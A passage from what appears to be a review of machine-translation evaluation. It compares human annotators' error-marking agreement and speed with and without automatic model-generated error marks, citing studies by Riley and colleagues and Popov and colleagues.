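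Riley and colleagues avoided the problem of shared suggestions by comparing marks from entirely separate groups of people. For Chinese to English, F1 between two people's first attempts was 0.31. It rose to 0.36 when one person had revised their own marks and the other had revised a third person's. For English to German, it rose from 0.32 to 0.39. Neither group had seen the other's marks, so the increase can't come from copying.

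Automatic marks also helped annotators. Riley and colleagues' reference was a set of human marks that a second person had revised, with no influence from a model. For Chinese to English, F1 against this reference was 0.33 for people who started from scratch and 0.38 for people who started from automatic marks; for English to German, it was 0.37 and 0.43. With a different human reference, the gains were smaller, and one of the Chinese-to-English gains disappeared. Starting from automatic marks also took 12% less time for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German.

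Part of these gains could still come from chance overlap, which increases when two people both mark more text. Revision adds marks, and F1 doesn't correct for chance. But people also agreed more often on which of two translations was better, or whether they were equal. For English to German, that agreement rose from 57% to 66% when both sets of annotations were revised human marks.

Popov and colleagues tried something similar with their much stronger combination of three models. Linguists first annotated 600 translations alone, then saw the models' reports and revised their work. Their marks per segment rose from 5.6 to 7.0 (26%), and their average accuracy score fell from 76.6 to 72.3. A second look alone might account for most of the increase in marks, rather than the models finding errors the linguists had missed. Popov and colleagues had no group that took a second look without the reports,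 and in Riley and colleagues' study, people who reread their own marks without any suggestions ended up with about 19% more for Chinese to English and 31% more for English to German.
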